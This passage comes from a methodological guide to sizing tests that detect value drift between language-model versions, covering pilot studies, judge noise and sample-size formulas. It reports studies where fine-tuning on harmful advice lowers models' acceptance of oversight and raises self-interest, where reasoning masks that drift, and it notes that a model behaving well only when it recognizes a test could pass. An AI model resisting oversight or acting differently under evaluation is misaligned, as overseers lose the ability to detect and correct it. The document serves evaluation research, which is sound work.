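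In the fourth demonstration, Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Confidence intervals that ignored the choice of judge and wording should have contained the right value 95% of the time, but their coverage fell to 78% as the amount of data grew. The corrected intervals stayed at 95%.

When a tester uses only one judge, adding items makes the interval less likely to contain the true drift, because the interval narrows while the error from using that judge stays the same size. Suppose that in the running example the drift found by different judges varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. An ordinary 95% interval based on one judge would contain the true drift about 93% of the time with 100 items, 81% with 690 items and 46% with 5,000. The judge's error has little effect in the smallest test because the error from chance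 is larger.

### Why these findings are compatible

Wang found that randomness in the answers is usually the largest source of noise, while repeated ratings made almost no difference in Messing's safety data. These findings don't conflict, because they describe different quantities.

Averaging reduces some sources of noise more than others, so each source's share of the variance can change. In Messing's safety data, judges' disagreements about particular items (item × judge) account for 44% of the variance of a single score but only 16.7% of the variance of the average score. The average spreads these disagreements over 423 combinations of item and judge (141 × 3), but spreads differences in the judges' strictness over only three judges.

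The ideology ratings show the same effect more strongly. Judges' overall strictness accounts for 1.7% of the variance of a single score, and the item × judge interaction accounts for 12.8%. But in an average over 150 items and three judges drawn from a larger pool, strictness would add about 20 times as much variance as the interaction (1.7/3 compared with 12.8/450).

The repeats also differ, since a judge rescores the same saved reply in the safety demonstration, while the tested model answers the question again in Wang's data. A tester therefore can't use the finding that repeated judging adds little precision to decide whether to collect more replies from the model.

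Messing's figures are for a score itself, whereas Wang's are for the difference between two models' scores. If a tester uses Messing's MMLU estimates to plan a paired comparison, the 43% from differences between questions cancels. That leaves the 21% from questions that are unusually hard for one model and the 20% from chance in the answers. Those figures come from models made by different companies. Two versions of one model probably have more hard questions in common, which would lower the 21% and make chance the larger part, as Wang usually found.

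Most of the judge's overall strictness also cancels out in a before-and-after difference. Suppose a lenient judge scores the earlier version at 93% and the later one at 88%, while a strict judge scores them at 89% and 84%. The fall is 5 points with either judge. The 43.8% in the safety data is therefore a serious problem when reporting a safety score, but a much smaller one when measuring drift with a fixed judge.

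The cancellation is exact only if the judge shifts both versions' scores by the same number of points, which becomes unlikely as scores approach 100%. Messing's safety scores averaged 94%, and switching to a statistical model better suited to such high rates raised the item × judge share from 44% to 87%. The exact shares shouldn't be applied to another battery.

An interaction between version and judge doesn't cancel when the versions are compared. Suppose the later version accepts stop orders as often as before but now adds a sentence about the risks of stopping. One judge may read that sentence as a condition and score the reply 0, while another still scores it 1. The judges would then disagree about whether the model has drifted, and more replies or items wouldn't settle it. Stanford AIMS Lab treats such model-specific quirks as separate from a judge's leniency. Messing's framework analyzes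 the tested model and the judge one at a time and doesn't estimate the interaction between them. That estimate may be the most important one missing for a drift test that uses a model as judge.

### Biases that judges share

Adding judges helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error in tracking pupils' learning, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Requiring a unanimous vote made the results worse, as did giving more weight to models that did better on teaching benchmarks.

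Judging pupils' learning is much less direct than judging whether a reply accepts an order, so the 15% may not apply to judges in a drift test. But the study shows that a panel of models can agree closely and still be wrong, which produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

A bias shared by the judges does little harm to a drift test if it affects both versions equally, but it does harm if it depends on something that changed between them, such as reply length. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into simulated ratings, and the usual checks of reliability and agreement with human raters did not detect it. It appeared only when Kishore tested directly whether the gap between the judge models' ratings and the human ones grew with length. If an update makes a model wordier, judges with that preference could report a change in values when only the length has changed. To look for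 this, a tester can check whether score differences follow length differences and have people score a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.

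## Measuring the noise in a pilot study

The number of items a drift test needs depends on three variances that a tester rarely knows in advance: the sampling variance of each version (σ_A² and σ_B²) and the between-item variance of the drift (ω²). A pilot study is a small trial run that estimates these variances, but it is usually far too small to show whether the model has drifted. The same is true of medical pilots, where a common rule is to use 12 participants per group. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, that rule is based on how precisely 12 people can estimate a variance, rather than on the power to detect an effect.

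### Collecting the replies

Suppose the company in the running example pilots its test with 30 of its 100 items. It should draw the 30 at random, since the first 30 written may be simpler than the rest. If each item has several paraphrases, the company should include all of them with the item, as Miller recommends for such groups, so that the pilot captures how similar the answers within a group are.

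Each version then answers every item at least twice, under the settings planned for the main test. If each version answers only once and an item changes from aligned to not aligned, you can't tell whether the model drifted or the reply varied by chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* likewise points out that, for benchmarks with a model as judge, you can't calculate the noise floor from a single run. Two replies per item from each version come to 120 replies.

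The judge should score some of these replies twice, because it may not give the same reply the same score each time. Kaplan had a judge rate 20% of the items twice in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The judge's inconsistency made up 8% of the variance of a paired score. The pilot's σ² already includes this noise, since the judge scores each new reply afresh, so the tester shouldn't add it again.

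Finally, the tester should repeat one version's run on another day or another server. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared 14 deployments of language models over two days. Thirteen varied no more between days than within a day. The exception, gemini-3.8-flash, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs within a day, so a one-day pilot would have found no variation, but one or two prompts got a different label on the second day.

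The software that runs a model can affect its results more than the date does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 73% to 85% depending on which of six programs ran it, although five of the six were within about 1 point of one another. Changing only the graphics processor had much less effect on accuracy in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), where a small model's output differed in about 58% of calls but its accuracy never differed by more than 1 point.

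One repeat can reveal a large difference between servers but isn't enough to measure a small one. It is mainly useful for judging how far to trust a comparison with stored replies.

### Estimating the variances

To estimate the sampling variance of one version, the tester first calculates a variance for each item:

within-item variance = sum of (score − item's average score)² / (K − 1)

The average of these over all items is σ². The divisor is K − 1 rather than K because the item's average is calculated from the same few replies, so they lie closer to it than to the item's true aligned rate.

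With two replies scored 0 or 1, the within-item variance is 0 if they agree and 0.5 if they differ. At an aligned rate of 89%, two replies differ about 20% of the time, so in a typical pilot of 30 items, the replies differ on 6. The estimate of σ² is then 6 × 0.5 / 30, or 0.10. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 when computing each item's variance would give 0.05, and adding items would not correct the error.

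For the between-item variance of the drift, the tester subtracts the earlier version's average score from the later version's on each item, and calculates the variance V of these differences across items (with divisor n − 1). V includes the chance that remains after averaging K replies, so the tester has to remove it:

ω² = V − σ_A²/K − σ_B²/K

In the running example with two replies per item, V is 0.1225 on average. Subtracting 0.05 for each of the two versions gives the correct value of ω², 0.0225. A tester who skips the subtraction will estimate ω² as 0.1225, more than five times the correct value.

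This mistake inflates the number of items the test seems to need and makes extra replies look less useful than they are. For a 5-point shift, the plan would require about 1,010 items instead of 690 with one reply per item, and about 450 instead of 130 with ten.

Wang tested the correction on the MATH500 problems by drawing 5 answers per question and comparing the estimates with those from about 1,000 answers per question. Without the correction, the error was still about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions. Miller omits the subtraction because he assumes that K is much larger than 1. But in the running example, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.0425 even with ten replies per item, nearly double the true value, so it is better to make the correction for any K.

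The result can be negative when V happens to be low. A negative result doesn't prove that every item drifted equally, so a plan that sets ω² to zero may be too optimistic.

### What a null test leaves out

A null test compares two independent sets of replies from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects both sets equally. About 5% of 95% intervals should therefore miss zero. If many more do, the intervals are probably too narrow, perhaps because the analysis treats paraphrases as independent items.

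Null tests can also expose programming errors. In Kaplan's study of cheaper ways to run models, one condition used a text-generation method that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Testing this condition during development exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

The difference between the two sets also directly measures sampling variance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected fresh replies from 16 endpoints on 500 items each to detect providers that had changed the model behind an API. They used repeated collections to estimate how often replies differ when the model has not changed.

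A tester who has to plan before the new version arrives may have only a null test. Its between-item variance in drift is zero by construction, because a model can't drift from itself by different amounts on different items. A plan based on the null test alone therefore has too few items to reliably detect a real drift that varies between items. The table shows the consequences for a 5-point fall and a target of 80% power. The last row is the earlier case of a very consistent model that reverses its answers on one item in 20.

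| Design | Items according to the null test | Items needed | Actual power with the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, one reply per item | about 630 | about 690 | 76% |
| Running example, ten replies per item | about 63 | about 130 | 49% |
| Very consistent model, one reply per item | about 63 | about 210 | 33% |

The error is small when random variation in the replies dominates, and large when averaging or a consistent model has removed most of it. The null test gives the right variance for planning in one case, when the aim is to show that a model has not changed, because the plan then assumes a true drift of zero on every item.

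One remedy is to assume a pattern of drift. Suppose some items each fall by an amount h, the rest don't move, and the average fall is δ. The share of items that fall is then δ/h, so the average squared fall is (δ/h) × h² = δh. Subtracting the square of the average gives

ω² = δ(h − δ)

For an average fall of 5 points, ω² is 0.0075 if the affected items fall by 20 points, 0.0225 if they fall by 50, and 0.042 if they fall from 89% to zero. A cautious tester can plan for 0.042, though ω² could be larger if some items rise while others fall.

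The other remedy is to measure a deliberately altered model. A tester with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on partly harmful data. With a closed model, a system prompt may be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase. The general instruction resembles broad drift and the narrower ones resemble concentrated drift, so a tester could use both kinds to see how much ω² varies.

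The altered model should run with the same settings as the main test. Kaplan's study of cheaper ways to run models included two degraded models whose losses were known from earlier work. Both losses were about twice as large as predicted, because the new run used random sampling and added a set of harder problems.

### How far to trust 30 items

A variance estimated from n items has a typical relative error of √(2/(n − 1)) if the differences are roughly bell-shaped. For 30 items this is 26%. Differences between yes-or-no scores have heavier tails, and in the running example the error is closer to 31%.

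If the main test will use the same number of replies per item as the pilot, the tester can plan directly from V. With two replies per item, the running example needs about 380 items to detect a 5-point shift. A pilot with an error of 26% either way could easily lead the tester to plan for 280 or 480 items instead.

*Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes Browne's way to allow for this, which is to plan with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate itself. To calculate the limit, the researcher multiplies the estimate by k/χ², where k = n − 1 and χ² is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Browne recommends the 80% limit, which is meant to give the main study its intended power after at least 80% of pilots. Sim and Lewis use the 95% limit.

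| Items in the pilot | Typical error in the variance | Multiply the planned items by (80% limit) | Multiply by (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 43% | 1.57 | 2.40 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.14 | 1.29 |

After a 30-item pilot, the plan for 380 items would therefore grow to about 500, or to 630 for a more cautious tester.

If the main test will use a different number of replies per item than the pilot, the tester has to split V into its parts, and the estimate of ω² is much less reliable than V. In the running example, the typical error in V is 0.03 or more, which is larger than ω². Only a tenth of the items drift, so a pilot of 30 items contains about three that drift, and about one pilot in 24 contains none. It is safer to plan with the larger of the pilot's estimate of ω² and the value from an assumed pattern.

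Variances between judges or templates are even harder to estimate, because a pilot includes so few of them. In Kishore's simulated example, the variance between three models used as raters was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings of the instructions. Capable judges are scarcer, so researchers may have to treat them as fixed.

A small pilot can show which source of noise to reduce first. Messing reports that one pilot led to the same general recommendations as a full run eight times larger. On MMLU, a 30-item pilot was enough to show that additional model calls should go first to more questions, then to more prompt wordings.

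A fixed number of replies borrowed from another study is a poor substitute for a pilot. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) originally recommended set numbers of repeats for auditing which brands a model suggests, but withdrew them because they were based on synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two repeats gave a reliability of 0.80 across 250 distinct questions, while five repeats gave only 0.27 across five versions of a single question. These numbers don't carry over to drift tests because they measure how reliably prompts can be told apart, which a drift test doesn't need to do. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the paper's protocol.

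The company will probably want to reuse its 120 pilot replies in the main test. *A tutorial on pilot studies* recommends combining pilot and main data only if the researchers planned this beforehand. Otherwise, a tester could look at the pilot's drift, continue only if it seems interesting, and then use the same replies again as evidence, even though their drift may have been due to chance.

### A worked case: Kaplan's drift study

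Kaplan's drift study of October 2026 applies most of this procedure to two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. The batteries for self-interest and acceptance of oversight each had 30 items with six paraphrases per item, and a third battery had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Each version of a model answered every question twice, giving 360 replies for each of the first two batteries.

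The null tests worked as expected. On self-interest, the two sets of replies from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, but the average difference over 40 versions and settings was only 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests.

Each self-interest comparison is with a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct advice. Kaplan then divided the variance of these comparisons into three parts. Kaplan estimated the scorer's share by scoring 600 replies again, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the models' share from the null test. The remainder is mostly real variation in drift from question to question.

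| Model and harmful share of its training data | Drift (points) | Scorer | Chance in the replies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | −1.2 | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | −12.1 | 7% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% | −30.4 | 3% | 82% | 15% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% | −42.9 | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| Llama, 75% | −18.6 | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Llama, 100% | −30.6 | 2% | 84% | 14% |

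Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision much more than using a better scorer. Kaplan measured only how consistently one classifier scores the same reply, so the scorer's small share of the noise doesn't contradict Messing's finding that the choice of judge can be the main source of noise.

The shares also describe single replies. Kaplan averaged 12 replies per item, which shrinks the part of the variance due to chance but not the rest. For Qwen trained on 100% harmful advice with reasoning off, correlation among replies to the same item tripled the variance of the measured drift (a design effect of 3.0). About two-thirds of the variance in the final result therefore came from that correlation, even though the part not due to chance was only 25% of the variance for a single reply. More replies to the same 30 items would have helped less than the table suggests.

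### How small a drift Kaplan's test could detect

With 30 items, the minimum detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where about 95% of replies were aligned. Replies varied more for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, and the minimum rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. Detecting a 5-point drift in those cases would take 50 to 140 items. The minimum detectable drift on the battery of harmful requests was 11 to 23 points.

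These figures come from comparisons with little or no drift, so they have the same weakness as a plan based on a null test. The 3-point figure implies a standard error of about 1.1 points. At a dose of 90% harmful advice, where self-interest fell by 8.7 points, Kaplan's confidence interval implies a standard error of 2.4 points. Some of the increase comes from uneven drift, and some from replies that vary more as the aligned rate falls. A tester who expects similar drift should assume that 30 items can detect a change of about 7 points, not 3.

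The 3-point figure also leaves out differences between servers, which were up to about 3 points. In one comparison, unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, such as those that misread the question as being about the user. So the servers may have differed mainly in how often they produced such replies.

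### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's fine-tuning used 6,000 medical questions at every dose and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
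| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models drifted steadily as that share rose. The 4.7-point fall at 25% was not significant, but the test could not rule out a fall of up to 9 points. At 75%, the models drifted 30 points with reasoning off, while the 90% interval with reasoning on lay entirely within 3 points of zero.

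Measurements of Qwen's internal activations supported the results obtained with reasoning off. At the 75% dose, a measure linked to power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful model. But training on correct advice shifted the same measure about twice as much as the harmful content shifted it further, so the measure alone can't identify harmful training.

In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less. Under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model didn't appear to be reaching a bad answer in its reasoning and then concealing it.

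Kaplan suggests that the training may have mainly changed the model's direct answers, because its examples contained no reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the original safety training to influence the answer again. Scores near 100% also leave less room for differences, but that can't explain a 30-point gap.

A pilot that measured only variance would have led to the wrong choice of setting. Noise and the minimum detectable drift were both lower with reasoning on, but at the 75% dose the answers barely drifted. Each setting that users get therefore needs its own pilot.

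### The preliminary run and the study's limits

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight because they had moved most in a preliminary run with 47 items on seven values. With new items, the fall in self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12, and the fall in oversight from about 16 points to less than 3.

Selection explains some of the shrinkage, but small pilots give erratic estimates even without it. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* simulates 20 pilots of 34 people each, all with the same true effect. If researchers had gone ahead only when the confidence interval lay above the smallest important effect, 11 of the 20 pilots would have led to a main trial.

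Kaplan's results come from models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, two topics of harmful advice and one training-set size. Most doses had only one training run, so the sharp change at 90% could partly reflect those particular runs. The study didn't test closed models or providers' updates, so its noise shares may not apply to them.

When Qwen used up its token limit while reasoning, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which may also have hidden some drift. A later experiment that cut long reasoning short and kept the answer found a drift of about 4 points at the 75% dose, where the main experiment had found almost none. Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drifts and noise shares after the experiments, so they show what the test could detect but were not used to choose its size. All the questions looked like tests, so a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognizes a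 test could still pass, although how test-like an item looked did not predict how much it drifted.

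## How many items and how many replies per item

A pilot study gives estimates of ω² and of each version's sampling variance. A short formula uses these estimates to calculate the number of items the test needs. It also shows how much a second or a twentieth reply to each item would help, so the tester can compare the price of extra replies with the price of extra items.

### Deriving the formula

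The minimum detectable effect, δ, is 2.8 standard errors at the usual error rates. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, written z_α/2, which sets the false alarm rate, and 0.84, written z_β, which sets the power. For any pair of error rates,

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE

For a paired comparison with K_A replies per item from the earlier version and K_B from the later one, SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n. Substituting this and solving for n gives

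n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Miller published this formula for language models in November 2024. Earlier tools did a simpler version of the calculation. In *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020), for example, the user enters the expected mean and standard deviation of the paired differences and gets back the size of the test set. Miller's formula keeps the sampling variances separate from ω², so it can also show the effect of having the model answer each question several times, which a single standard deviation can't.

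Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable effect of a test whose size is already fixed:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Because n grows with the inverse square of δ, detecting a moderately smaller effect takes many more observations. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in the memories that models store, could detect an effect of about 0.033 with 172 observations. It observed an effect of 0.009, between a quarter and a third of that size. Detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as many observations, so the study could not distinguish a small effect from none.

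Both versions of the formula assume independent items, and enough of them for the average difference to follow a bell curve.

### Miller's two examples

The first example has no sampling variance and an ω² of 1/9. To detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power, the test needs

n = 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions

Miller concludes that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions.

The value of 1/9 contains a slip. Miller assumes that each model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. In that case

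ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12

and the answer is 727 questions. A value of 1/9 would fit a correlation of one third. The formula itself is still correct, and the gap between 727 and 969 shows how much the correlation matters. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 would require about 1,020 questions and a correlation of 0.7 about 440. Two versions of one model probably agree more closely than that, and would need fewer.

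Miller's second example fixes the number of questions at 198 and gives each model a sampling variance of 1/6. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is

2.80 × √((1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 198)

which Miller gives as 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, each 1/6 becomes 1/60 and the effect falls to 7.5 points. (Without intermediate rounding, the figures are 13.3 and 7.6.) Unlimited answers would bring it down only to about 6.6 points, so ten are enough for most of the possible gain.

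### The running example

In the running example, ω² is 0.0225, the two sampling variances add up to 0.20, and the company wants to detect a 5-point shift. With K replies per item from each version, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (0.0225 + 0.20/K) / 0.0025

| Replies per item from each version (K) | Items needed for a 5-point shift | Total replies from both versions | Shift detectable with 100 items |
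|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 1,398 | 13.2 points |
| 2 | 385 | 1,540 | 9.8 points |
| 5 | 197 | 1,970 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 134 | 2,680 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 103 | 4,120 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 84 | 8,400 | 4.6 points |
| No limit | 71 | – | 4.2 points |

The 699 in the first row replaces the earlier figure of about 690, which came from rounding s to 47 points.

Asking for more replies per item reduces the number of items needed but raises the total number of replies. That total, 2nK, is proportional to Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B², so in this example each increase of one in K adds about 140 replies. A tester with a large bank of unused items should therefore ask each item once. Repeated replies make sense when items are scarce or hard to write.

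The company could detect a 5-point shift with its existing 100 items by collecting 22 replies per item from each version, or 4,400 replies in all. But this plan depends heavily on ω², the variance that a pilot estimates least accurately. The next table keeps the summed sampling variance at 0.20 and the average fall at 5 points, and changes only how the drift is spread across items.

| Pattern of drift | ω² | Items needed, K = 1 | Items needed, K = 20 | Items needed, unlimited replies |
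|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of items fall by 20 points | 0.0075 | 652 | 55 | 24 |
| A tenth of items fall by 50 points | 0.0225 | 699 | 103 | 71 |
| About 1 item in 18 falls by 89 points | 0.042 | 760 | 164 | 132 |

With one reply per item, a wrong guess about ω² changes the number of items needed by less than 10% in either direction. The guess matters more with 20 replies per item, where detecting the most concentrated drift takes three times as many items as detecting the most even drift. If the company uses only its 100 existing items and the drift is concentrated, the test will have about 60% power, and no number of extra replies would raise that to 80%. Writing 64 more items and collecting 20 replies to each item would give the test at least 80% power in all three cases.

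The number of replies per item, K, can differ between the two versions. If the company has saved 20 replies per item from the earlier version and collects one per item from the later version, it needs 401 items, compared with 699 when both versions answer once. However, differences between servers can distort a comparison with stored replies.

### Averaging helps most in a paired comparison

Extra replies improve a paired comparison more than a single model's score, because pairing removes most of the noise that averaging replies can't reduce. The table gives Wang's full HumanEval example, with 164 problems and two models that each solve about half. The last column multiplies the unrounded standard errors by 2.8, except in the bottom row, which uses Wang's rounded range.

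| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points | 3 to 6 points |

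Using both methods cuts the standard error by a factor of three to six. Getting the same reduction only by adding problems would require 9 to 36 times as many problems.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that averaging repeated runs makes single scores only slightly more precise. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts, and calculated how far unlimited runs could reduce the variance of each model's score. For the median model, the variance would fall by a factor of only 1.34, which would narrow the confidence interval by 14%. For the model with the noisiest answers, the interval would narrow by 23%. There was little randomness to average away because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

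The equivalent factor in the running example is 0.2225 / 0.0225, or about 10, which would narrow the interval by 68%. Pairing explains part of the gap, because Zhou and colleagues' figure includes differences in difficulty between problems. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which made answers more consistent than at the settings many users get.

Averaging can also make a trivial shift significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the difference is certain to be significant. In a drift test, the same could happen with a 1-point shift spread evenly over the items.

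### The cheapest number of replies

If the tester knows what an item and a reply cost, the formula gives the cheapest K. Let c_item be the cost of writing and checking one item, and c_reply the cost of generating and judging one reply. Both versions answer each item K times, so

total cost = n × (c_item + 2K × c_reply)

Write S for the summed sampling variance, σ_A² + σ_B². Since n is proportional to ω² + S/K, the total cost is proportional to

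(c_item + 2K × c_reply) × (ω² + S/K)
= c_item × ω² + 2 × c_reply × S + 2K × c_reply × ω² + c_item × S/K

The first two terms don't depend on K. The third grows in proportion to K, and the fourth shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The sum of two such terms is smallest when they are equal:

2K × c_reply × ω² = c_item × S/K

Solving for K gives

K = √(c_item × S / (2 × c_reply × ω²))

Suppose a reply costs $0.01. If an expert writes and checks each item for $2, the best K in the running example is √(2 × 0.20 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.0225)), or about 30. If a language model drafts the items and a person only skims them, at $0.20 each, the best K is about 9.

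| K | Items | Total cost at $0.20 per item | Total cost at $2 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | $154 | $1,412 |
| 5 | 197 | $59 | $414 |
| 9 | 141 | $54 | $307 |
| 20 | 103 | $62 | $247 |
| 30 | 92 | $74 | $239 |
| 50 | 84 | $101 | $252 |

At $2 per item, any K from 20 to 50 keeps the total cost within about 5% of the minimum. It makes sense to choose a K at the low end of that range and write more items, because this protects against an underestimate of ω² for a few extra dollars.

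A consistent model requires far fewer replies per item. For the very consistent model described earlier, with an ω² of 0.0475 and a summed sampling variance of 0.02, the best K is about 6 when each item costs $2 and 2 when each item costs $0.20.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for one model's score, without the 2 because only one model answers. They also find that using a somewhat different number of runs from the ideal widens the interval only slightly. If five runs per problem is ideal at a given price per problem, keeping five would widen the interval by 1.3% at ten times that price and by 9% at a tenth of it. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) had already given a more general version for timing software, where a tester can repeat a measurement, restart the program or rebuild it. The best number of repeats at each level depends on how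 long a repeat takes and how much results vary, both at that level and at the one above it.

### Experiments with a fixed budget

Messing simulated estimates of models' accuracy on MMLU, comparing different ways to use the same number of calls. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new questions first, then on new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. Each simulation estimated a single score, so differences in difficulty between questions account for much of the advantage of new questions.

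Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested a paired comparison, which is closer to a drift test. Their system searches the web and then answers a question from the documents it finds. They compared a version that plans all its searches in advance with one that adapts each search to earlier results. Three designs each used about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
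|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

A "search" here is a complete sequence of four queries. The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five answers per search. Rereading the same documents helped little because it repeated only the last step, which contributed little of the noise. The same reasoning suggests repeating the whole task when testing an agent, not just the final reply.

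The result depends on measuring efficiency by the number of tokens used. The design with the most questions required 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the design with repeated answers. When Ning and colleagues measured efficiency by monetary cost instead, they could not tell which of these two designs was more efficient.

A tester can also vary K by item, collecting more replies where the aligned rate is near 50% and replies are noisiest. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating an item, or a whole task, once the estimate is precise or has stopped improving. In nine trial runs with about 200 items and up to ten replies each, it would have cut the number of replies by 57 to 97%. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the replies by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. An error of 2.2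 points is large relative to a 5-point target, so a drift test would need a stricter stopping rule.

### Why replies don't count as items

A common mistake is to calculate the number of pairs a test needs and then reach it by repeating a few items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes this mistake in its own planning. The study used 36 tasks to test whether a certain kind of feedback helps models edit code. A standard formula gave a requirement of 55 pairs of results per model, which the researchers converted into two runs per task. They then did 13 runs per task, for 468 pairs. But the power still depended on the 36 tasks, "which no calculation sized." For one model, the minimum detectable effect in some comparisons was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points.

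Replies can make up for a shortage of items only if the claim is about those items alone. For fixed items, ω² is no longer a source of error and the minimum detectable effect becomes

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / (nK))

Only the product nK matters here, so 50 items with 20 replies each are as good as 1,000 items with one reply each. The table applies both formulas to 50 items, using the variances from the running example.

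| Replies per item from each version | Detectable shift on these 50 items | Detectable shift in the wider value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 points | 18.7 points |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 6.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 5.9 points |

With 20 replies per item, the company could detect a 4-point change in how the model answers these 50 items. But with 50 items, it could not reliably detect a 5-point change in acceptance of oversight, no matter how many replies it collected.

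Treating every reply as an independent item gives the wrong interval, whether the claim is about new problems or the fixed set. When Zhou and colleagues pooled 495 runs (99 problems with five runs each), the interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set. The opposite mistake is to measure only the variation between reruns but make a claim about ability in general. Messing found this mistake in the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test of AI agents. Those intervals separated four of the 16 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard, but none remained separate after Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

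A fixed-item claim requires repeated replies, but it doesn't need them for every item. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. Their design runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses how many of the paired runs disagree to calculate how far the score could be from the result of all 4,400 runs. Compared with choosing 1,100 runs at random, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

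### Using the probability of the answer

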